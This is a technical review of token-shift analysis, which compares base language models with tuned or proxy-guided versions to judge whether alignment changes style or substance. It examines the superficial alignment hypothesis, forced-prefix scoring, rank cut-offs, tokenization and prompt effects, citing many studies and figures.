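# Classifying token shifts between base and guided language models as stylistic or substantive

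## What is compared, and what "style" and "substance" can mean

Researchers use token-shift analysis to find out what further training, or steering during use, has changed in a language model. They run the same text through the model with and without the change, find where its predictions differ, and classify the words there as style or content. If most of them are words such as "However" and "Sure", researchers usually conclude that the change affected the model's writing style but not its knowledge.

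### Tokens and models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given some preceding text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" 0.90 and "a" 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.07 over tens of thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each place in a response where a token is picked is called a position. The distribution at a position depends on all the text before it, so changing one early token can change every later distribution.

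A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and so it continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also repeat the question or add new ones. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists these last two habits among those of untuned models. A tuned model is a base model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) have changed through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kind of responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check.

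A guided model keeps the weights of the base model, while another model alters its next-token choices during decoding. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main example, proxy-tuning, which adds to a large base model's scores the difference between a small tuned model's scores and those of its untuned version. In one of the paper's examples, a word problem about a woman who sells eggs, the base model Llama-2-13B answers "$16" and stops. The guided version works through the arithmetic and reaches the correct $18. Whether guidance changed the style of that response or its substance depends on how the two words are defined.

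### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the interest in the question goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges found the model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. To explain this, the researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A corollary is that if tuning is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

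The experiment tests the corollary but does not measure what the 1,000 examples changed, and a small training set could in principle teach substance too. Lin and colleagues therefore called this support indirect and offered token shifts as direct evidence, since a token-by-token comparison shows where two models' predictions differ. Chen and colleagues similarly object in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) that few-example tuning and clever prompting show that superficial means can achieve alignment to some degree, but not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial.

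Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also challenge the hypothesis directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first copy's responses in 84.4% of comparisons. When the researchers tuned models on increasing numbers of task examples, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned form from a little supervised training and then improved its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

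In the Raghavendra study, "style" means keeping to a prescribed answer format, and GPT-4o judged it on whole responses. This differs from labelling single tokens, so a token study and a response study can reach opposite conclusions about the hypothesis without contradicting each other.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis to its wording, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. Critics have taken it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Supporters have pointed variously to small training sets, small changes to the weights, and well-designed prompts. The paper proposes instead to measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access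 to the pretrained model. The hypothesis holds if many otherwise complex tasks need only short programs. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the three base models tested had exceeded 29.6% unaided. Program length can be measured, at least as an upper bound, but this version of the hypothesis drops the distinction between style and substance, so it does not help someone decide how to label a shifted token.

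### From shifted tokens to a conclusion

The argument from token shifts has five steps. The first two follow how Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe their procedure in *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts*.

1. Score a text with both models. Take a response, often one that the tuned or guided model wrote, and record both next-token distributions at every position, given the same preceding text. For the base model this text is a forced prefix: it may contain words that the base model would hardly ever have produced.
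2. Mark the shifted positions, where the two models differ by more than a stated cut-off. One yardstick is the base rank, the place that the tuned or guided model's token takes in the base model's list of tokens, ordered by probability.
3. Label the token at each shifted position as style or content.
4. Count the labels.
5. Conclude that tuning, or guidance, changed mainly the class with the larger count.

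Researchers still use this procedure. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies it to models after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and displays the shifted words as word clouds.

The size of a shift is calculated from the models' probabilities, but classifying the shifted token requires a judgment about language. Suppose that in an invented response of 200 tokens, the chosen token's probability differs by more than 0.5 between the models at 12 positions, and we count these as shifted. Five hold discourse markers, words such as "However" or "So" that signal how parts of a text relate. Three hold polite phrases, and four hold content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs). If discourse markers count as style, style makes up 8 of the 12 shifts, or 67%. If they count as reasoning, style makes up only 3 of the 12, or 25%, so the same probabilities lead to the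 opposite conclusion.

Published studies differ in this way. Lin and colleagues class discourse markers such as "However" as stylistic. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which compares models tuned on mathematics, lists the shifted words "But" and "So" as "logic-related". Both labels are defensible, because the same word "But" can introduce a polite caveat or open a check on the previous line of a proof.

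The kind of token also doesn't determine how far a position shifts. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model with a version tuned by RLVR. It counted a position as strongly shifted if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions, which is zero when they are equal, was above 0.1. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at these positions, but the models barely differed at the overwhelming majority of places where it occurred, so a word can rank high on a list of shifted tokens simply because it is common.

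A measured change in vocabulary does not by itself show a change in style. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compares how often medical language models use each token before and after further training, and warns that this measure captures "a lexical surface shift rather than style as such".

### Local meaning and downstream effect

The other label, "substantive", is also ambiguous. A token shift can be substantive because it changes the meaning of its sentence (local meaning) or because it changes the rest of the response, including whether the answer is correct (downstream effect).

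Replacing "But" with "However" at the start of a sentence seems stylistic. Both words signal a contrast, and the swap appears to change neither the claim nor what is likely to follow.

Changing "is" to "is not" reverses the local meaning, as in "This mushroom is edible" and "This mushroom is not edible". The models' outputs differ at the token after "is", where one model puts "not" and the other puts "edible". Because "not" is a short, common grammatical word, a rule that sorts tokens by word type could group this reversal with function words such as "the" and "of".

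The third swap replaces a bare answer with "Let's", so a response to the egg problem might open with "Let's" instead of "$16". The word "Let's" makes no claim about eggs or money, so it contributes little local meaning. But it tends to introduce worked steps, which may lead to a different number. The LIMA paper, which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, also describes a stylistic habit that seemed to affect quality. Training responses that first acknowledged the question generally improved the model's performance, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that this opening worked like the prompt "let's think step-by-step".

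Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) later measured how large such an effect can be in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's responses and let the model write the rest. When responses began with a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", Olmo-3-7B solved 78% of the problems in the mathematics set MATH-500. Without the fixed opening, it solved 42%, and its counterpart tuned by reinforcement learning solved 75%. Extra length does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses about twice as long but led to scores below the unaided model's.

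The researchers also replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a portion of the training data and retrained the model. Opening with "Chicken" yielded 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data, close to the 38.3% for "Okay" in the same retrained model. The opening word's effect therefore depended on the contexts in which it appeared during training rather than on its dictionary meaning. The effect also depended on position. In a further test, "Okay" had little local meaning wherever it was inserted, but inserting it at the first or second paragraph gave 69–71%, compared with 38% for no insertion, while inserting it at the third to sixth paragraphs gave only 23–30%.

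The main experiment changed no weights, so the ability to solve those extra problems was already in the base model. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. It also undermines a common reading of the token counts, which treats shifts at uninformative words as unimportant. Affecting correctness is different from bringing in new knowledge, and the word "substantive" can blur the two.

A claim about downstream effect also has to specify the outcome, because changing a token can affect the length of the reasoning much more than its accuracy. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took the first 200 tokens of existing chains of reasoning, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue. In one small model, changing an opening "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the average remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6%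 to 86.3%.

A small token in the middle of a response can also decide the answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a boy invites four friends and all the children share 75 cookies. After "There are 4 friends", the model's most likely next token was a comma, and the solution went on to divide by four, leaving out the boy. An adjustment that reduced the model's tendency to choose very common tokens made "invited" the next word. The solution then counted five children and correctly gave each 15 cookies. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not isolate that token's effect.

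Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such points by restarting GPT-3.5's responses from each position with the probable alternative tokens. They expected most swaps to alter only surface features, and many responses remained stable. But 27% of the 30 GSM8K questions tested had at least one abrupt change in the likely final answer, while none of the coin-flip puzzles did. Some of these changes occurred at content words, and others at tokens as minor as an opening bracket.

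### What is at stake for guidance

If guidance changes only style, a small guide can pass on its style to a large model but not knowledge of the task, and anyone who wants a competent specialist model must tune the large model itself. Liu, Han and colleagues concluded from their own token analysis that instruction-tuning "mainly influences reasoning and style, rather than increasing the model's knowledge". They group reasoning with style, whereas a division between style and everything else would group it with knowledge.

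Their test scores make style and substance harder to separate. Llama-2-70B scored 9.6% on GSM8K alone and 32.0% when guided by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. A guide of the same size tuned on mathematics problems raised the score to 53.9%. That guide scored only 40.6% alone, so the large model must have contributed ability of its own. On trivia questions, a guide tuned for the task raised the score from 45.2% to 62.7%. Part of that gain may be style, because answers count as correct only if they match a reference wording.

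Style is a less likely explanation for the last case, in which the researchers trained a small model on news articles and used it to guide GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent events. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Guidance could change only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which leaves little room for style, so this small gain probably reflects facts from the articles. Findings about a guide tuned for chat therefore may not hold for one tuned on news.

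## Whose text is scored

In the usual setup, which Lin and colleagues follow, the tuned model writes the text that both models read. At position t, the base model receives the question and the tuned model's tokens o₁ to oₜ₋₁. If the base model's most probable next token is oₜ, the token the tuned model chose, the position is unshifted. Otherwise, the analysis records a disagreement. In both cases, oₜ is added to the prefix for position t + 1, so the base model always continues the tuned model's text rather than its own.

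*Nudging* (2024) applies the same setup to larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b. Liu and colleagues use the setup for proxy-tuning, with the guided model generating the text.

### What the forced prefix hides

Lin and colleagues illustrate their findings with a question about a dog breed. Llama-2-7b-chat begins its response with "Thank you for asking! The" and then names the Chihuahua. Given the same opening, the untuned Llama-2-7b also names the Chihuahua, and most of the words about the dog's weight and length are unshifted too.

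This shows that the base model can produce the fact from that point in the text, but not that it would have done so on its own. As an invented example, suppose that the base model would write "Thank you for asking! The" in one response out of 100,000, and that after this opening it gives "Chihuahua" a probability of 0.9. The forced-prefix test records only the 0.9. The probability that the base model writes the opening and then the breed is 0.9 × 0.00001, or 9 in a million. Its overall chance of answering correctly also depends on its other possible responses, which could reach "Chihuahua" through many different openings or repeat the question and never answer. The practical way to estimate that chance is to let the base model write many responses and count the correct ones.

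*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for prefilled text in general. Samples taken after a prefilled token show how likely the continuation is given that token, but not how likely the token itself was.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) follows a model as it learns to imitate another, and tests it on fixed prefixes that it wrote before training. After 40 training steps, the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions on those prefixes had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are equal. But for 99% of the prefixes, the probability that the model would write them had also fallen.

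When base models write alone, the gap between them and guided models is often large. In *Sparse but Critical*, the base model's predictions barely differed from those of one reinforcement-learning version at over 98% of the positions in that version's responses. But when each model wrote its own solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved about 8% and the trained version about 25%.

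A forced prefix can also supply part of the answer. Once the tuned model has written "Chihuahua", the base model needs much less knowledge to predict the word when it comes up again, and the name narrows the range of likely weights. Similarly, in the egg problem from the previous section, once the guided model has written "16 - 3 =", the base model only has to subtract. The guided model has already done the harder step of working out that the three eggs eaten at breakfast should be subtracted from the sixteen.

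### Evidence that the knowledge was already there

Lin and colleagues instead take the Chihuahua example to show that both models have the same knowledge from pretraining, and that "a proper prefix can trigger" it. A good argument for this is that the words "Thank you for asking! The" contain no information about dogs, so if the base model then names the right breed, the information must come from its own weights and the question. The argument is strongest for the first mention of a fact and weakens as the prefix gains more related facts.

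Translation is a stronger example. *Prefix Text as a Yarn* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the base model Llama-2-7B on translation from English into Ukrainian. It scored 0.2 on spBLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, often because such a model continues in English. When it was given the first two tokens of a tuned model's translation and wrote the rest itself, its score rose to 23.0, compared with 24.0 for the tuned model. Two tokens can't contain a whole translation, so the base model must already have been able to translate.

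The tokens did have to be relevant. For English to Chinese, the same method raised the score from 7.7 to 13.3, while randomly chosen Chinese words left it between 6.2 and 8.0, so a useful prefix does more than indicate the language. Zhan and colleagues also found that the two models' distributions became much closer after a single token of the tuned model's output. Some of the agreement that a forced-prefix analysis measures at later positions therefore results from forcing the earlier tokens.

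Better evidence for the defenders comes from a prompt that cannot leak the answer. Lin and colleagues put the same prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing general instructions and three example responses, before every question. GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of responses written entirely by the base model, Llama-2-7b, at 3.14 out of 5 with a bare template and 4.16 with the fixed prompt, close to the chat model's 4.26. If most of the facts become available after three examples on unrelated topics, tuning can't have been their main source.

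Failure to state a fact in free writing also doesn't prove that a model lacks it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three instruction-tuned models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. *Inside-Out* counts a fact as known if the correct answer ranks above the wrong ones, so by this definition the model knew these answers but couldn't express them.

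Both readings of the Chihuahua example can therefore be right. The base model probably contained the fact, as the superficial alignment hypothesis requires. But that doesn't establish how reliably the model would have stated it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use the base model untuned.

### Text written by the base model, or by both

Researchers can also reverse the setup by letting the base model write and checking where the tuned model would have departed from its text. In on-policy distillation, likewise, a student model writes and a teacher model provides the target probabilities at each position. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models trained with this method.

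Reversing the setup changes which positions exist. The base model answers the egg problem with only "$16", which has few positions, so a disagreement at the first one would be a large share of the total. The guided model's text has well over a hundred positions, most of them inside worked steps that the base model never began.

The choice of text may also change how competent each model appears. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model finish each other's solutions to MATH-500 problems. Alone, the smaller model solved 73.8% and the larger 85.8%. The smaller model did better when given more of the larger model's solution, while the larger model did worse when given more of the smaller model's. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline of this kind in the teacher model when the student's solution is wrong, and *Meet Students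 Where They Are* (2026) proposes training teachers on student-written prefixes to counter it. If the same holds for base and tuned models, scoring the tuned model's text makes the base model look more capable than it is alone, and scoring the base model's text makes the tuned model look less capable.

Some findings hold whichever model's text is scored. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning that aimed to reduce invented facts, and scores both models' texts. In both cases, the average KL divergence was higher at names and other details that a fact-checking system rejected than at those it confirmed: 0.0166 versus 0.0127 on the original model's text, and 0.0187 versus 0.0151 on the trained model's text. The overall rise between the two texts is harder to interpret, because KL divergence depends on direction and the researchers switched the direction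 along with the text.

Finally, both models can write freely, which shows what a user would get, but their token positions no longer line up. If one response opens with "The" and the other with "Thank you", their fifth tokens can't be meaningfully compared, so the comparison has to use whole texts. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* pools the token counts from each model's answers to 216 prompts and compares the totals. The totals would not change if a caveat moved from the end of an answer to the beginning, so this method would miss the move. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) places each text on several stylistic dimensions and finds that the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 varies by genre.

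*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing distributions only at the first token of the answer, before either model has written anything. It therefore measures nothing after that token.

### Names in pieces

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often split names and rare words. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, about the creators of Superman, "Siegel" becomes "Sie" and "gel", and "Shuster" becomes "Sh" and "uster". The first piece largely determines the rest, so a model that would never have generated the name Siegel itself can still predict "gel" after "Jerry Sie".

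An invented surname might be three tokens long. Suppose the base model ranks the first token ninth, but ranks each of the other two first once the preceding tokens are in the text. Counting by token gives one shifted position and two unshifted ones, although the base model would have chosen a different name. If a response contains ten three-token names, and the base model predicts the first token of only four but all the later tokens of every name, then 40% of the names are unshifted, compared with 24 of the 30 tokens, or 80%.

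The same is true of numbers. The Superman response gives the year 1938 as four separate digits. The "1" and "9" are easy to guess for a comic-book hero, so most of the historical knowledge is in the last two digits.

Style words can also be split. Lin and colleagues list "Rem", the start of "Remember", among the shifted tokens. But common words such as "However" and "Here" are usually single tokens, while names and technical terms are often several, so the extra unshifted positions fall mostly on content. This favours the conclusion that tuning doesn't change content. One remedy is to count a word as shifted if any of its pieces is. Another is to multiply the pieces' probabilities. If the base model gives the three pieces of a name probabilities of 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, the whole name has a probability of about 0.019, so the two high values no longer hide the low one.

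### Which two models

The choice of models determines what a shift can be evidence of.

| Pair | What a shift shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base and directly tuned | Training changed this model's prediction | Whether a small guide could cause the same change |
| Base and guided | The guide changed the large model's prediction | Whether training the large model would do the same |
| Small tuned and small untuned | The guide favours some tokens over others | Whether this is enough to change the large model's choice |

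The last two pairs are easy to confuse because proxy-tuning adds the small pair's shift to the large model's scores. Suppose that, at two positions in a text, tuning raised the small model's score for "There" by 2 points and left "The" unchanged. If the large base model scores "The" at 5 and "There" at 4 at the first position, the guided scores are 5 and 6, and "There" moves ahead. If it scores them at 9 and 4 at the second, the guided scores are 9 and 6, and "The" stays ahead. The small pair's shift is the same at both positions, but the large model's first choice changes only at the first.

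Direct tuning and guidance aren't interchangeable either. On GSM8K, Llama-2-13B scored 6.6% alone and 26.4% when guided by a small chat model, while its own chat version scored 32.4%. Liu and colleagues' token analysis compares the base model with the guided one, so it describes the effect of guidance and gives only indirect evidence about the effect of chat tuning the 13B model directly.

These comparisons are simplest when both models use the same tokens. *SimpleOPD* (2026), which distils between models with different tokenizers, matches two tokens only if they cover exactly the same characters. If one model reads "Siegel" as one token and the other reads it as two, the method leaves those tokens unmatched because there is no unique way to divide the single token's probability between the two pieces.

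### The prompt template

Even when both models are given the same response, the text before it may differ. Chat models use a template that puts markers around the user's message and often includes a system prompt, a block of general instructions. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-chat its official template, including a system prompt telling it to be helpful, safe and socially unbiased. They gave the base model a short template with the headings "Query" and "Answer", without these instructions.

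The measured shift therefore combines the effects of tuning and the prompt. This matters most for refusals and safety disclaimers, which Lin and colleagues count among the main products of tuning and which the system prompt also encourages. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a prompt alone can do. It compares Qwen3-0.6B with an identical copy that also received safety instructions, on 500 of the model's own responses to harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". An analyst who saw only those tokens could easily attribute the difference to training.

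The base model was not trained on the chat template's markers, so giving both models the template would not be neutral. A better check is to run the base model on the same response with and without the system prompt. If a shift disappears when the base model receives the prompt, the prompt can explain it without a change in weights.

### Greedy and sampled text

Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding so that others could reproduce their results, and *The Imitation Game* follows them. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, even when the second is almost as likely. In the Superman response, after "two American comic book", the chat model gives "artists" 48.35% and "writers" 45.42%. The base model puts "writers" first at 58.21% and "artists" third at 13.19%. Greedy decoding picks "artists", so the token's base rank is 3. With sampling, the chat model would pick "writers" about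 45% of the time, and in those cases the base rank would be 1.

Sampling can also make base ranks show a shift where there is none. If two identical models give one token probability 0.6 and another 0.4, the chosen token has base rank 2 in 40% of samples. Measures that compare whole distributions avoid this problem. *Sparse but Critical* applies such a measure to 32 sampled responses per problem, so its results don't depend on a single response to each problem.

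Greedy text can also vary between runs. Computers process prompts in batches, and the composition of a batch can change the calculated scores slightly, which is enough to reverse a near tie between tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports a test in which this made 53.8% of a small model's greedy responses to mathematics problems diverge. If researchers publish the generated tokens along with the prompts, others can score exactly the same text.

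## Rank categories and their cut-offs

To find where the two models disagree on the same text, Lin and colleagues check only how high the base model ranks the token that the tuned model chose at each position. This is simpler than comparing the full distributions, which contain tens of thousands of probabilities per position.

### Base rank and the three classes

Lin and colleagues write η (the Greek letter eta) for a token's base rank, its place in the base model's list, and divide positions into three classes:

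- unshifted (η = 1): the token is also the base model's first choice;
- marginal (1 < η ≤ 3): it is the base model's second or third choice;
- shifted (η > 3): it is the base model's fourth choice or lower.

In their description, the base model is still likely to sample a marginal token but rather unlikely to sample a shifted one. This describes probability, but the classes depend only on rank.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* uses a variant, the difference between the token's ranks in the two models. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token always ranks first in the tuned model, so the difference is η − 1. Under sampling, base rank can show a shift even when the two models are identical. The variant avoids this because the token has the same rank in both models, so the difference is always zero.

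### The published shares

Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts from five existing datasets, 800 to test helpfulness and 200 to test harmlessness with malicious or provocative requests. They compare three pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b with Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-7b with Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and Mistral-7b with Mistral-7b-instruct. Llama-2-7b-chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they classify the other two tuned models as supervised fine-tuned.

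In Llama-2-7b-chat's greedy responses, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, so 92.2% were among the base model's top three. These figures are averages over 1,000 examples for Llama-2-7b-chat and its base model only. Vicuna had 82.4% unshifted, 12.8% marginal and 4.8% shifted tokens, and Mistral-7b-instruct had 82.2%, 12.5% and 5.2%.

The main text gives the shifted share as 5–7%, but the three pairs range from 4.8% to 7.8%, with a mean of 5.9%. The highest figure is from the pair with 92.2% of tokens in the top three, which leaves 7.8% outside it. These results agree with the 5–8% that Lin and colleagues give on their project page and in the paper's conclusion.

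Even at these low percentages, the two models differ many times in a response of average length. Llama-2-7b-chat's responses averaged 247 words, so a rate of 7.8% would come to about 19 shifted positions per response even if every word were a single token.

The words that shifted often for Llama-2-7b-chat include "Thank", "Hello", "Please", "However", "cannot" and "apolog", the start of "apologize". Vicuna's list includes "Here", "There" and "typically", and Mistral-7b-instruct's includes "Sure", "truth", "fair" and "harmful". Most of these words support the claim that tuning taught the models to sound like a polite and cautious assistant. But "programming", "advice", "information" and "individuals" also appear, and the lists give no frequencies, so they don't show how much of the 7.8% consists of stylistic words.

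The prompts and templates probably shaped these lists too. A fifth of the prompts were designed to provoke unsafe answers, so refusal words had many chances to appear. The words in Mistral-7b-instruct's list also resemble a safety instruction, perhaps because of a system prompt. Lin and colleagues used a system prompt wherever a model's developers recommended one.

The first entry in all three lists is the marker that ends a response, which is neither a style word nor a content word. Base models tend to run on, but the template may also contribute. It puts the base model's answer after an opening row of backquotes, so the natural way to finish is with a closing row. A base model could therefore predict that the answer is over and still rank the end marker low.

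### Moving the cut-off

The procedure does not require a cut-off of 3. If every position with η > 1 counts as shifted, the share of shifted positions for Llama-2-7b-chat rises from 7.8% to 22.3%, or from about 19 positions in a 247-word response to about 55. The shares for Vicuna and Mistral-7b-instruct rise to 17.6% and 17.8%. For Llama-2, a researcher could truthfully report either the 22.3% of positions where the chat model's token differs from the base model's top-ranked token or the 7.8% where it falls outside the base model's top three.

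The appropriate cut-off depends on how the base model would be used. Under greedy decoding, the base model's text departs from the tuned model's at the first position where η exceeds 1. A second or third choice can appear only under sampling. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which trains models to reason about mathematics, replaces the fixed 3 with an adjustable threshold k and gives 3 as an example. *Nudging* keeps the cut-off at 3.

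Averaging the ranks avoids a cut-off but can hide a few very low-ranked tokens. Lin and colleagues report that the average base rank falls below 5 soon after the fifth token, and conclude that the tuned model's choice is usually in the base model's top five. The average doesn't show how often this happens. If the token at a given position ranks first in 990 responses and 300th in another ten, the average rank is about 4, although the base model would almost never have produced those ten tokens. The plot counts ranks from 0 instead of 1, so a value of 5 on it corresponds to η = 6.

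Response length affects the share of shifted positions at any cut-off, because shifts are more frequent near the start. Suppose a response has 10 shifted positions in its first 50 tokens and 2 in every 100 after that. The shifted share is 8% at 150 tokens and 3.6% at 550 tokens, even though the shifts at the start are the same. *Think Outside the Policy* warns that absolute positions can mislead when responses differ in length.

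### Where rank and probability disagree

A token's rank does not reflect how far apart the probabilities are. Suppose the base model's five most likely tokens at one position have probabilities of 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and the tuned model picks the fifth. At another position, the base model's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and the tuned model picks the second. The rank-5 token counts as shifted and the rank-2 token as marginal, although the base model would sample the rank-5 token twelve times as often.

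A token's rank sets an upper limit on its probability but no useful lower limit. A token of rank η can't have a probability above 1/η, since the tokens ahead of it are each at least as probable and all the probabilities add up to 1. A shifted token therefore has a base probability of at most 0.25. The marginal class includes tokens that are nearly as probable as the top token and tokens that the base model would almost never produce.

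The unshifted class can also include tokens whose probabilities differ between the two models. If both models rank a token first, then η = 1, even if the base model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the tuned model gives it 0.99. With sampling, the base model would produce a different token 70% of the time.

A difference of one rank can change a position's class. In the Superman response from the previous section, the chat model wrote "artists", which the base model ranked third, so the position is marginal. The base model ranked "authors" fourth, with a probability of 5.95%. Had the chat model chosen "authors", the position would have counted as shifted, even though "authors" is closer in meaning than "artists" to the base model's first choice, "writers".

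Several near-equivalents can lower one another's rank in this way without any change in content. This is likely at the start of a sentence, where many openings are possible. Of the 32 words shown in Llama-2-7b-chat's list, 15 begin with a capital letter, including "However", "Additionally" and "So". Base rank may therefore exaggerate shifts where discourse markers usually appear. But the capitals would also be expected if tuning changed how sentences open, and only the base probabilities could distinguish the two explanations.

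The opposite error can occur when only two answers are plausible. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7b-instruct whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. It answered "No" and said the company was still called Facebook, Inc. The untuned Mistral-7b, given their fixed prompt, answered "Yes" and named Meta Platforms. The paper doesn't report base ranks for the wrong answer, but "No" could easily be the base model's second choice after such a question, which would make the position marginal. If the base model then predicted the rest of the response from that "No", the response would contain no shifted positions even though its one fact was wrong.

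### The same classes after other kinds of training

Later studies apply the classes to training with other aims. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examines continual pretraining, in which a base model trains on more text about a field, here medicine or mathematics, to gain knowledge of it. The paper compares ordinary continual pretraining, which updates all the weights, with its own method, also called ADEPT. This method copies the layers that contribute least to general ability and trains only the copies.

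The shifts were measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and the medical analysis covered 645,496 tokens. Full medical pretraining shifted 5.61% of tokens, and ADEPT shifted 2.18%. The description refers to positions "in the input text", so it is unclear whether the tuned model wrote whole responses, as in Lin and colleagues' study, or predicted the next token at each point in existing text.

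*The Imitation Game* uses the same description, but its "base" models had already been through instruction tuning, so its shares do not measure the change from a pretrained model to an assistant. The training problems were programming-contest problems rewritten as everyday stories. One version of each model was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions to these and to other mathematics problems. Another was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of RLVR in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. On reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, 5.5% of tokens were shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% after GRPO.

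The table sets these results beside those of Lin and colleagues. The last column counts every η > 1 as shifted.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted (η > 3) | All with η > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 22.3% |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% | 17.8% |
| Medical pretraining, all weights | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% | 24.41% |
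| Medical pretraining, ADEPT | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% | 11.22% |
| Mathematical pretraining, all weights | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% | 14.55% |
| Mathematical pretraining, ADEPT | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% | 8.49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | 21.1% |
| GRPO on reasoning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

The cut-off can change the order of the rows. With η > 3, full medical pretraining appears to change fewer tokens than Llama-2-7b's chat tuning (5.61% against 7.8%). With η > 1, it appears to change more (24.41% against 22.3%). Neither comparison shows which kind of training changes a model more, because both the models and the scored texts differ.

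Comparisons within a study are fairer but still depend on the cut-off. The share of shifted tokens after supervised fine-tuning is about 27 times the share after GRPO if a shift requires η > 3, and about 4 times if it requires η > 1. Almost all of GRPO's changes to the top-ranked token fall in the marginal class, which fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that RLVR mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

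### Does a small share mean a superficial change?

Lin and colleagues treat the small share of shifted positions as a reason to doubt that tuning is necessary, since tuning "only affects a very minor part of base LLMs". They infer from the few shifted positions that the change is small, and from its small size that it is superficial. The first inference is sound if "small" just means few positions. The second assumes that all positions are about equally important, which the Facebook answer contradicts. Facts often take up few tokens, so tuning could change many of a model's answers while leaving most of the words the same.

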